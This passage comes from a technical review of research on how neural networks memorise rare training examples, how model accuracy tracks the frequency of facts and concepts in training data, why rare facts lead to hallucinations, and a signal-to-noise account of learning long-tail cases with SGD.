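Memorisation can be measured in a real data set, even though nobody knows the true subpopulations that the theory assumes. Feldman defines the memorisation score of a training example as the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on the full set, minus the probability that it does so after training without that example. If a network always labels a photograph correctly when trained with it, but only 10% of the time when trained without it, the score is 0.9. He also proves that the average score is almost exactly the gap between training and test accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.24.

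Measuring the scores directly would mean retraining the network many times without each example, which takes millions of runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated the scores with only thousands of runs by training each network on a random 70% of the training set. Any one image was in the training data of about 70% of the networks, and the difference in accuracy on that image between the networks that trained on it and those that didn't estimates its score. The difference between the same two groups' accuracy on a test image estimates the training image's influence on that test image. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 for ImageNet.

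About 32% of the ImageNet training images had scores of at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang removed these images and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of random images lowered accuracy less, by about 2.6 points, probably because most random images are easy and resemble others that remain. The 0.8-point difference is modest but notable, because the high-scoring images included mislabelled ones, whose removal should improve accuracy. But a network may also learn general features from the high-scoring images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of memorising their labels.

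Their other experiment tests the theory more directly. If a memorised image helps mainly with its own subpopulation, removing it should damage accuracy on one or a few similar test images and leave the rest alone. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image of the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points:

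| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in them | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Feldman and Zhang then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images from these pairs. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and accuracy on the 888 paired test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Some drop on the paired images was expected, since they had been chosen for their sensitivity. But this drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost overall, so the removed images had contributed almost nothing to accuracy on the other 91% of the test set.

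Some of these pairs are artefacts of CIFAR-100, which contains many near-duplicates. When an influence was above 40 percentage points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs. A developer could not count on such close matches in deployment, so the CIFAR-100 figures probably overstate the practical benefit. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 40 points, and most of those pairs show similar-looking images from different sources. The networks memorised much less on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each has many examples.

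Feldman and Zhang also found that the images with high memorisation scores were a mix of unusual but correctly labelled images and ambiguous or mislabelled ones. A developer who deletes the high-scoring training examples will therefore delete some rare cases along with the errors. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the training set, such as a person's judgement of the image or a second example of the same kind.

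### Models that cannot make exceptions

A model can benefit from rare examples only if it is flexible enough to treat them differently from common ones. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with film reviews. Each review is scored by its number of positive phrases minus its number of negative ones. Positive reviews cluster around a value above zero, which can be called +1, and most negative reviews cluster around −1. A minority of negative reviews praise the premise at length before dismissing the film, and these cluster around +3.

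A linear classifier has one cut-off on this scale, so it cannot put the middle cluster on one side and both outer clusters on the other. If half of all reviews are negative and a share p of those are typical, the linear classifier's error approaches (1 − p)/2 as the clusters move further apart. For p = 0.9 that limit is 5%, and more data would not lower it. Bolatov and colleagues prove that a classifier with a separate cluster for the unusual negative reviews can bring its error arbitrarily close to zero if the clusters are far enough apart.

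Bolatov and colleagues present this as a case for memorisation, but it shows something weaker. In most of their simulations p was 0.9 and the training set had 7,000 examples, so the unusual cluster contained about 350. Learning a cluster from that many examples is ordinary fitting, and they acknowledge that their flexible classifier is only as complex as the data require. Their proofs also assume that the spread of the clusters and the value of p are known in advance.

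Bolatov and colleagues then tested the idea on SST-2, a set of sentences from real film reviews, using the small language model DistilBERT. They trained all of one version and only the last layer of another, which makes the second a linear classifier on fixed features. The linear version always had the higher error, and the gap narrowed slightly as they removed the most memorised sentences from the training set. Both results fit the theory, but full training also improves the features for all reviews, so only the narrowing of the gap is useful evidence about rare ones.

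Developers sometimes limit memorisation by compressing models to save memory or by training with differential privacy, which guarantees that no single training example changes a model's behaviour by much. Feldman calculated how much such a limit would raise the error for two groups of inputs, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. Each group has ten labels and 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies. Capping every memorisation score at 0.5 raises the error by at least 1.5 percentage points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller. He cites experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues on privacy and by Hooker and colleagues on compression that found the same kind of imbalance in real networks.

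### Memorising details that don't matter

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks, an accurate model has to store far more about its training examples than their labels, including details irrelevant to the answer. In one of these tasks, each example is a string of bits from one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the bits at certain positions, coin flips decide the others, and the model has to identify which cluster a new string came from.

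Suppose the strings have 1,000 bits and a cluster fixes 200 of them. Two strings from that cluster agree at about 600 positions: the 200 fixed ones and about half of the other 800. Strings from different clusters agree at about 500, give or take 16, so comparing a new string with the one training string from its cluster is enough to recognise it. But the model can't tell from a single string which 200 positions matter, so it has to keep information about nearly all 1,000. With ten training strings from the cluster, a position with random bits has only a 1 in 512 chance of being the same in all ten. The model could then keep the 200 or so positions that never varied and discard the rest.

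Brown and colleagues show that the information a near-optimal model must hold grows in proportion to the number of examples multiplied by their length, and that much of this information is irrelevant to the task. Holding it compromised privacy in their experiments with simple networks trained on artificial data, where they reconstructed an average of more than 97% of the bits in the singletons using only queries to the trained classifiers.

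The proof assumes that clusters are independent, so that examples from one cannot be used to learn which details matter in another. It also needs a training set small enough to contain many singletons. Brown and colleagues think a weaker result would hold without independence, but independence is the assumption that real data most clearly violate. A speech recogniser with only one recording in some accent also has thousands of recordings of other voices. It can learn from those that the hum of a microphone never changes the words, so it doesn't need to memorise the hum in the accented recording.

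### Borrowing features from common cases

A feature is a property that a model computes from an input and uses to make its prediction, such as whether a photograph contains a wheel. Features that a model learns from common cases may also help it with rare ones. In *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning*, Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2022) built an artificial language to study how much this helps.

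The language has 150 words, divided equally among five concepts such as dairy, meat and vegetables. Each sentence has nine words, and its sequence of concepts determines its category. If sentences had only five words, for example, the sequence dairy, dairy, vegetable, meat, vegetable could produce "cheese, butter, lettuce, chicken, leek" or "butter, yogurt, carrot, beef, lettuce". The training set covers 1,000 categories. In the hardest version, each category has one familiar sequence of concepts with five training sentences and one unfamiliar sequence with a single training sentence. The test uses new sentences from the unfamiliar sequences.

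Matching a new sentence to the training sentences by shared words does not work here. With 30 words per concept, an unfamiliar sequence of nine concepts can produce 30⁹ sentences, or nearly 20 trillion. About 74% of the time, a new sentence from that sequence has no word in the same position as the sequence's single training sentence, but about nine of the 6,000 training sentences will match it in two or more positions by chance. A model has to learn that "cheese" and "yogurt" are interchangeable, which it can do from the familiar sentences.

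Laurent and colleagues' neural network classified 99.8% of the new sentences correctly. A simple rule that copied the category of the most similar training sentence did just as well when it measured similarity with the network's learned features. With the best features that could be chosen before seeing any data, the same rule succeeded only 0.7% of the time. Laurent and colleagues prove that no fixed features could have raised the rule's success rate above 1.6%, averaged over all the ways of dividing the words into concepts. More rare examples hardly help a model with fixed features. With five training sentences for each unfamiliar sequence, the rule's success rate rose only to 2.2%.

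The result is evidence against the idea that a model must learn each rare case separately, but it is consistent with Feldman's conclusion. The category of an unfamiliar sequence is arbitrary, so the network must still learn it from the one training sentence. The learned features affect how many other sentences it can classify from that one. When Feldman extends his bound from single points to subpopulations, he multiplies the error added by an unfitted singleton by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor measures how closely a model's predictions on a training example match its predictions on the rest of that example's subpopulation. He proves that it is high for some simple methods and argues only by analogy that it should be high for neural networks. In the artificial language, the factor is close to 1 for the network, because one sentence determines the category of 20 trillion others.

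The language also makes rare cases unusually easy to learn. Each of its 150 words appears about 360 times in the training set, so an unfamiliar sentence is rare only in the order of its concepts. Laurent and colleagues also designed the network to process each word separately in the same way, which suits a language where each word always stands for the same concept. These advantages would not help with a rare case containing an element that appears nowhere else.

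Feldman and Zhang's data suggest that memorisation and feature learning are hard to separate in practice. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features fixed, and then trained thousands of new last layers on random subsets of the images. Only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The fixed features already placed the unusual images close to others of their class, so most of the memorising had happened while the network was learning its features.

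### Combining rare features

Memorised features may also help with combinations that never appeared in training. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study a model in which the correct output is the sum of contributions from the features present. The features occur independently, and a few are common while most are rare.

Suppose a training example has an output of 9, which is the sum of the contributions of its three features. Two of them are known from many other examples to contribute 3 and 1, so the third, which appears nowhere else, must contribute 5. Suppose a different rare feature can be worked out in the same way, from another example, to contribute 2. A model that has fitted both examples will predict that the two rare features together add 7, even though it has never seen them together. The 100,000 recordings in the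 earlier example probably included none with both overlapping voices and a coffee grinder. If the effects of those two conditions simply added up, the lack of such a recording would do no harm.

The calculation works because most training examples in Zhou and colleagues' model contain at most one rare feature. If the two rare features had appeared only together, the training examples would not have determined how to divide the 7 between them. The training method, which favors small weights, would have given each 3.5, producing the correct total for the pair but the wrong value for either feature alone.

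A wrong label also does more harm when a feature appeared in only one training example. Any error in that example's output carries over into the feature's estimated contribution, and no other example corrects it. These errors accumulate when an input combines t such features, and Zhou and colleagues show that the expected squared error is at most about tσ², where σ² is the variance of the errors in the training outputs.

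To see whether neural networks behave similarly, Zhou and colleagues trained them to add up the digits in three MNIST images. The digit 9 was the rarest in training, and every test input contained at least one 9, mostly in combinations the networks had never seen. A network that processed each image separately and then combined the results predicted the sums accurately, while one that took all three images as a single input did much worse. In another experiment, the training data included one example each of characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. Networks of the first design could handle test inputs with two of these characters, as long as they had memorised the training examples. When strong regularisation prevented them from memorising, performance dropped.

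These experiments depend on knowing where one ingredient ends and the next begins. Zhou and colleagues gave the successful network three separate images, whereas the voices of two people talking at once reach a microphone as one waveform. The right response to a combination also isn't always the sum of the right responses to its parts. Braking hard may be correct when a motorcyclist is lying in the road, but dangerous if the road is icy.

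Composition also can't supply a feature that the training set lacks. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on the test error when feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent β and the training outputs contain no errors. This bound shrinks at roughly the same slow rate as the missing mass. When the training outputs contain errors, their guarantee requires β above 2, where the tail is much thinner.

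## How accuracy follows frequency in large models

The networks in those experiments were small by current standards. Developers now train language models on trillions of words, so a fact missing from a smaller collection may appear in hundreds of documents. The strongest models still do worse on rare facts than on common ones, though the reason has partly changed. They seem to store most rare encyclopaedic facts but often fail to recall them.

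### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared how often facts appeared in training text with how well models answered questions about them. They used a program that recognises people, places and other entities to count the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then read one counted document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% answered the question and another 27% contained some relevant information, so the counts are rough.

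They tested three families of language models with between 125 million and 176 billion parameters, and accuracy rose with the document count in all of them. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On a line through those two results, with documents on a logarithmic scale, accuracy rises by ten percentage points for each tenfold increase:

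| Relevant documents | Accuracy on the line | Extra documents for the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | – |
| 100 | 35% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 9,000 |

Accuracy rises log-linearly with the number of relevant documents, so each equal gain requires multiplying that number by the same factor. Doubling the number of documents about a fact adds about three points, whether there were 10 or 5,000 to begin with. A collection five times as large, with the same mix of topics, would add about seven points. Switching to other sources would not change the mix much, because a question with many relevant documents in one of the five collections that Kandpal and colleagues searched usually had many in the others.

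Accuracy rises much more slowly here than in Feldman's theory, where one example can be enough to learn a whole subpopulation. This is probably partly because only a third of the counted documents contain the answer. Developers also tend to train language models on each document only once or a few times, but usually train image classifiers on the same photographs many times.

### Rare concepts in images

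Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a log-linear relation between accuracy and concept frequency in models that connect images with text. They took 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" and "brushing teeth", from 27 test sets and counted them in five training collections of up to 400 million captioned images. They counted an image only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging program also detected it in the picture. Captions alone would have been misleading, since the caption and the picture had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection.

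Udandarao and colleagues tested ten versions of CLIP, which matches images to descriptions, and 24 models that generate images from text. The CLIP models' accuracy on a concept rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the concept's frequency, for every design and training collection tested. The main result for the image generators is weaker evidence because it uses an automatic score for how attractive the images are, and a picture of the wrong bird can still be attractive. However, the researchers report similar trends for how well the images matched their prompts.

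More than two-thirds of the concepts appeared at almost negligible rates in the collections. Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried were less accurate on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, even though ImageNet has more classes to choose from (1,000). The gap seemed to narrow as models got larger.

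### Whether rare topics are harder in themselves

Low accuracy on rare topics could reflect their difficulty as well as the lack of data. For example, a tropical kingbird looks much like several other birds, and a question about an obscure treaty may be hard for anyone.

To check whether the rare questions were unusually confusing, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered the same questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, and so were language models when given a passage containing the answer. The rare questions were therefore not unusually confusing, although their answers may still be harder to memorise, which this check did not test.

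Udandarao and colleagues tested a different explanation, that models do well on common concepts because the training data contain near-copies of the test images. They removed the 50 million image-caption pairs most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million, and the log-linear relation remained. It also held for models trained only on synthetic images and captions. Neither test shows whether rare concepts, such as the wormsnake, are inherently harder to recognise than common ones, such as the goldfish.

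Retraining provides the best evidence that frequency itself matters. Kandpal and colleagues trained a language model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, the web collection described earlier. They sampled 100 questions from each range of relevant-document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the two did about equally badly on questions that had few.

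The deletions removed about 30% of C4 and shortened training by the same proportion, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from a generally weaker model. A third model trained without a random 30% of documents would have shown how much. The experiment also only removed documents that mentioned common facts, and did not add any that mentioned rare ones. It shows that models need those documents to answer the questions, but not that a rare fact would become easy if more documents mentioned it.

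### Model size and frequency together

Researchers can count facts more directly for the language model OLMo because its training data is public. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, after OLMo had trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalled it correctly was 0.93. The correlation appeared early in training and grew stronger.

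Some rare facts are easy for models, however. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that a version of OLMo named a star's constellation with 84% accuracy after seeing five worked examples, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. One possible reason is that many star names contain a form of the constellation's name, as Alpha Centauri does, so a model that has learned this pattern needs few examples of each fact.

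Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of frequency and model size together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, checked the references automatically, and scored them from 0 to 1. They estimated how common a topic was in the training data from its number of scholarly publications, which ranged from fewer than 50 to millions. For 16 models of conventional design, they fitted this formula:

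quality = σ(a × log₁₀ P + b × log₁₀ S + c)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The middle of the curve is nearly straight, which gives the log-linear relation, and the ends are flat because quality cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. The formula explained about 60% of the variation in quality. In the straight part, ten times as many publications raised quality by about 0.08, and ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in three of the four model families. Making a model ten times larger therefore helped about as much as 600 times as many publications.

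Smith and colleagues interpret the result as a signal-to-noise ratio inside the trained model when it recalls a fact, rather than in the input or during training. A model stores more facts than it has dimensions, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. The signal is the strength of the stored fact, which grows with the fact's frequency. The noise is the typical overlap, which is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions, so quadrupling the dimensions would halve the noise. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data are consistent with this account but don't rule out other explanations.

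The test may also exaggerate the effect of frequency. On a broad topic, a model can list the ten most famous papers, but a topic with fewer than 50 publications has few correct answers.

### From storing to recalling

The frequency effect still appears in more recent tests. *ShadowBench* (2026), which asks about people and things without naming them, found that the leading models it tested did better on popular subjects than on obscure ones in every category, and that this difference grew with model size. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), biographies written by the language model Llama 3.1 70B contained a substantially smaller share of correct claims when their subjects were rare. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also concludes that failures on rare knowledge persist despite larger models.

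In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) examined whether such failures come from storage or recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test storage, they gave a model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and checked whether it could complete the statement or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A model had to answer each of the four correctly in more than half of its attempts.

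They compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21 |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83% | 96% | 12.5 |

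Multiplying the first two rows shows that, without reasoning, the model both stored and recalled about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. If it had stored the rare facts as often as the popular ones, the 24-point gap would have shrunk by only about three points. For this model and these facts, frequency now mostly affects recall rather than storage. In smaller models, storage is still a large part of the problem. Gemma 3, a family of open models, failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

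These results make an earlier forecast look too pessimistic. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that matching people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B has. But they varied only the number of parameters, while later developers also changed the data and the training methods. The two tests also differ, since page views are only a rough proxy for frequency in training data. Even a little-read Wikipedia article covers something that somebody thought worth recording, so the result may not extend to more obscure facts, such as those in a village newsletter. The text leading up to a fact may also have helped models guess a few answers they had not stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

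A single correct answer can also hide incomplete knowledge. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on rare facts that have more than one verified answer because accounts of them differ. The three strongest models gave at least one verified answer for 97.3% to 97.8% of the facts. But the best open model with more than a trillion parameters gave all the verified answers for only 52% of the facts, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5.5%.

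### What reasoning adds

Reasoning models write out intermediate text before they answer, which can help with factual questions that need no calculation, such as where Oasis first played, as well as with mathematics. Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts it had not stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps models find what they already contain. For Gemini 3 Pro, it helped more with rare facts than with popular ones.

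In *ShadowBench*, models often wrote out the missing name in their reasoning, which turned an indirect question into a direct one. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that generating related facts first can also help models answer. But when those facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false too. Selecting reasoning that contained no false statements improved accuracy.

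Models don't always use reasoning well for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved their answers to factual questions, although they didn't need this instruction for mathematics or coding. Further training with rewards for correct answers also improved recall. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, reasoning substantially improved complete recall for some leading models but sometimes made answers worse, because a model settled on one account of an event and omitted the other.

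### Why missing facts can force false statements

A model that cannot supply a fact may produce a plausible false statement, called a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data sets a minimum rate of false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

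The main example is birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern a person whose birthday appears there only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of new birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays never appeared. Names don't predict birthdays, so a guess is wrong 364 times in 365. If the model answers such questions as often as they are answered in text from that source, about 20% of its answers will be false.

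The model may have memorised every birthday that appeared once in its training data, so these are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. Their number only indicates how many other birthdays are missing from the data.

The formal bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

rate of false statements ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that are singletons, W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 20%, a billion examples and δ = 0, at least 19% of responses are false. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is less than 8%, because the √N term is much larger.

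A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues consider the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/W, and define δ as the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the two shares differed, scaling the probabilities of those responses up or down would reduce the average loss. The bound therefore matters most for models that have only been pretrained.

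The proof assumes that the training examples are independent, contain no errors and come from the same distribution as the questions. Errors in the text would probably make the problem worse. It also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so it does not cover arithmetic. The proof does not explain false statements about facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications are listed in several places, so false references probably have another cause, such as limited model capacity. The effect of model size that Smith and colleagues found fits that explanation.

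*Innovation* (2026) separates the original theorem's conclusion that calibrated models must make some false statements from its conclusion that the rate of false statements must be close to the missing mass. The second conclusion is precise only when the plausible statements missing from the training data vastly outnumber the training examples.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film entries, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false entries rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate can be lower than the share of singletons because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

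### Declining to answer

A model can avoid the bound by answering "I don't know" to every question about a birthday it has never seen. It then makes no false statements but declines much more often than its training text does. In the example, δ rises to about 20%, which lowers the minimum to zero. False statements are therefore not inevitable, and developers can teach a model to decline through training after pretraining.

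Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for that answer. On such a test, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

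### Looking facts up

A model that declines to answer avoids a false statement but leaves the question unanswered. With a search tool, it can look up the fact. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo family of language models the three Wikipedia paragraphs that a standard keyword search ranked as the best matches for each question. Accuracy improved at every level of frequency, most of all for rare facts, on which the models no longer did especially badly. The search was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph when a fact was rare.

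Those models were far weaker than current ones. Calderon and colleagues excluded search from their tests to measure what the models themselves had stored, so their 12.5-point gap for Gemini 3 Pro does not show how much worse the model would do on rare facts with a search engine. Search can help only if someone has published the fact where the search engine can find it. When it finds nothing, the model again has to guess or decline to answer, and Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring still applies.

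## The signal-to-noise analogy: a rare case as a weak signal in training

Language models often need far more examples of a rare fact than the single one that can be enough in Feldman's theory. The signal-to-noise analogy offers one explanation. It treats a rare case as a weak signal, and the amount of data needed to learn that case depends on where the noise comes from. If the noise comes only from the rare examples themselves, learning a case that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as much data. If common examples also add noise, it may take 10,000 times as much.

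### Noise from the rare examples alone

Suppose a speech recogniser has to learn how the people of a village pronounce its name. Each recording contains the usual pronunciation plus accidents of one speaker on one day, such as a cold. Averaging k recordings leaves the usual pronunciation unchanged and shrinks the accidents by a factor of √k, because independent accidents partly cancel. If s is the strength of the usual pronunciation and σ the typical size of an accident, then

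SNR in training = s ÷ (σ/√k) = (s/σ) × √k

A case with probability p appears about pT times in T training examples, so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to √(pT). Suppose s equals σ and the recogniser needs a ratio of 10, which takes 100 recordings of the name. Getting that many takes about a million training examples if one recording in 10,000 contains the name, and about 100 million if one in a million does.

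This calculation assumes that the learner can average the rare examples separately from the others, but SGD adds the updates from all examples to the same parameters.

### Noise from ambiguous common examples

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua worked out what harm those shared parameters could do. In their artificial data set, 90% of examples are slight variations on one ambiguous input, like the junction where turning left and turning right are equally safe. Each of these examples has one of two correct labels, chosen by a coin toss. The other 10% of examples are spread over many rare inputs whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and each rare input has its own fixed label.

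To learn a rare input, the network has to move its parameters far enough in one direction. Each appearance of the input moves them in that direction, so if it appears with probability p at each step, the signal after T steps is about pT.

The common input keeps pushing the parameters towards one label or the other, even after the network has learned the correct odds. These pushes average zero, but their sum drifts. Someone who tosses a coin 10,000 times, stepping forward for heads and back for tails, typically ends up about 100 steps from the start, because the typical distance covered by a random walk is the square root of the number of steps. In a space with d dimensions, a push in an unrelated direction also has only about 1/√d of its length along the direction that the rare input needs. The noise in that direction is therefore about √T × 1/√d, or √(T/d), and

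SNR in training ≈ pT ÷ √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The ratio has to reach at least about 1 before the rare input stands out, which requires

T ≥ 1/(d × p²)

Because p is squared, a case 100 times rarer needs 10,000 times as many steps. With d = 1,000 and one example per step, the formula gives:

| Probability of the case | Steps until it appears once, on average | Steps required by the formula | Appearances by then |
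|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 100 billion | 10,000 |

A case with a probability of one in a million has to appear 1,000 times, because by then the updates from the common input have drifted about 1,000 steps in the direction that matters. For cases with a probability above 1/d, the formula isn't useful, because it gives fewer steps than the case needs to appear once. In the top row, it gives ten steps, but the case appears only about once every 100 steps. A larger d lowers the bound. With d = 100,000, the one-in-a-million case needs only 10 million steps, or ten appearances.

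All these figures leave out constant factors, including the amount of ambiguity. If only a hundredth of the common examples had two correct labels, the required number of steps would fall to about a hundredth. A developer could reduce the ambiguity at junctions by giving the model the planned route, which shows whether to turn left or right.

### From one rare case to the whole tail

A long tail contains cases of every frequency, so after T steps SGD will have learned the cases above some threshold frequency and missed those below it. Under Zipf's law with exponent β, the kinds of input rarer than p have a total probability proportional to p^((β−1)/β), and this total is roughly the remaining error. If one appearance were enough to learn a case, the threshold would be about 1/T and the error would fall as slowly as the missing mass. With noise from ambiguous examples the threshold is about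 1/√(Td), which gives much slower rates:

| | β = 2 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Error from rarity alone | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/5) |
| Data needed to halve it | 4 times as much | 32 times as much |
| Error with noise from common examples | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/10) |
| Data needed to halve it | 16 times as much | 1,024 times as much |

The noise halves the exponent, which squares the factor by which the data must grow for the same improvement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare their rates with a classical rate of 1/T, which overstates the effect of the noise, because for β = 2 rarity alone already slows the improvement from 1/T to T^(−1/2).

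They offer the result as an explanation of why language models improve so slowly with more data. They cite the "Chinchilla law", which they say has an exponent below 0.1, so that reducing the error a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times as much data. That exponent matches an older result from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found that the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.095 in the amount of data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the Chinchilla model, fitted an exponent of about 0.28 to the part of the loss that more data can remove. With that exponent, reducing that part a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much data.

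Rarity alone could explain either exponent, so neither is evidence that noise from common examples is the cause. Rarity alone produces an exponent of 0.1 if β is about 1.11 and 0.28 if β is about 1.39, while the version with noise produces the same exponents if β is 1.25 and 2.27. One would need to know β independently to tell the two explanations apart.

For language, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take β = 2 as typical. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) found that the tokens in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, roughly follow β = 1, a much heavier tail. If a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens followed that law exactly, the 134 most common would make up half of all text and the other 31,866 the rest. The rates in the table require β above 1, so they don't apply to token frequencies. Facts and traffic scenes may have quite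 different frequencies from words, so a value of β for driving would have to come from driving data.

### How general the bound is

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that long tails and ambiguity together create "fundamental information-theoretic limits". Such a limit would apply to every learner, but they analysed only SGD. In their data set each rare input always has the same label, so a program that stored its training examples in a table could label a rare input correctly after storing it once. For an input with a probability of one in a million, the program would need about a million examples instead of a billion.

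Even with SGD, the noise may not last throughout training. The network in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's construction has one layer of neurons, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. When the sum is negative, a small change in the neuron's weights doesn't affect its output, so the gradient for those weights is zero and the example leaves them unchanged. In the network they describe as solving the task, a neuron responsible for rare inputs has a sum of about −9 on common inputs. Once training gets close to that state, the random updates from common inputs no longer reach the weights that store the rare cases. The random walk is plausible early in training, when many neurons still respond to everything, but they don't show that it continues.

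To reduce noise, developers usually shrink the step size during training, and some average the parameters over many steps. If the updates add up, however, the number of steps needed still grows as 1/p² with either method, because both treat rare and common updates alike. Suppose T full-size steps are followed by T steps a tenth as large. The signal is then 1.1pT and the noise √(1.01T/d), so the ratio is about 1.09 × p√(Td), compared with 1.41 × p√(Td) for 2T full-size steps. Averaging the parameters over a whole run halves the signal and reduces the noise to 58%, which lowers the ratio by 13%. Smaller steps and averaging are still useful because they let a parameter settle near its best value instead of jumping around it. To improve the ratio, training has to give common examples less weight or keep their updates away from the parameters that rare cases use.

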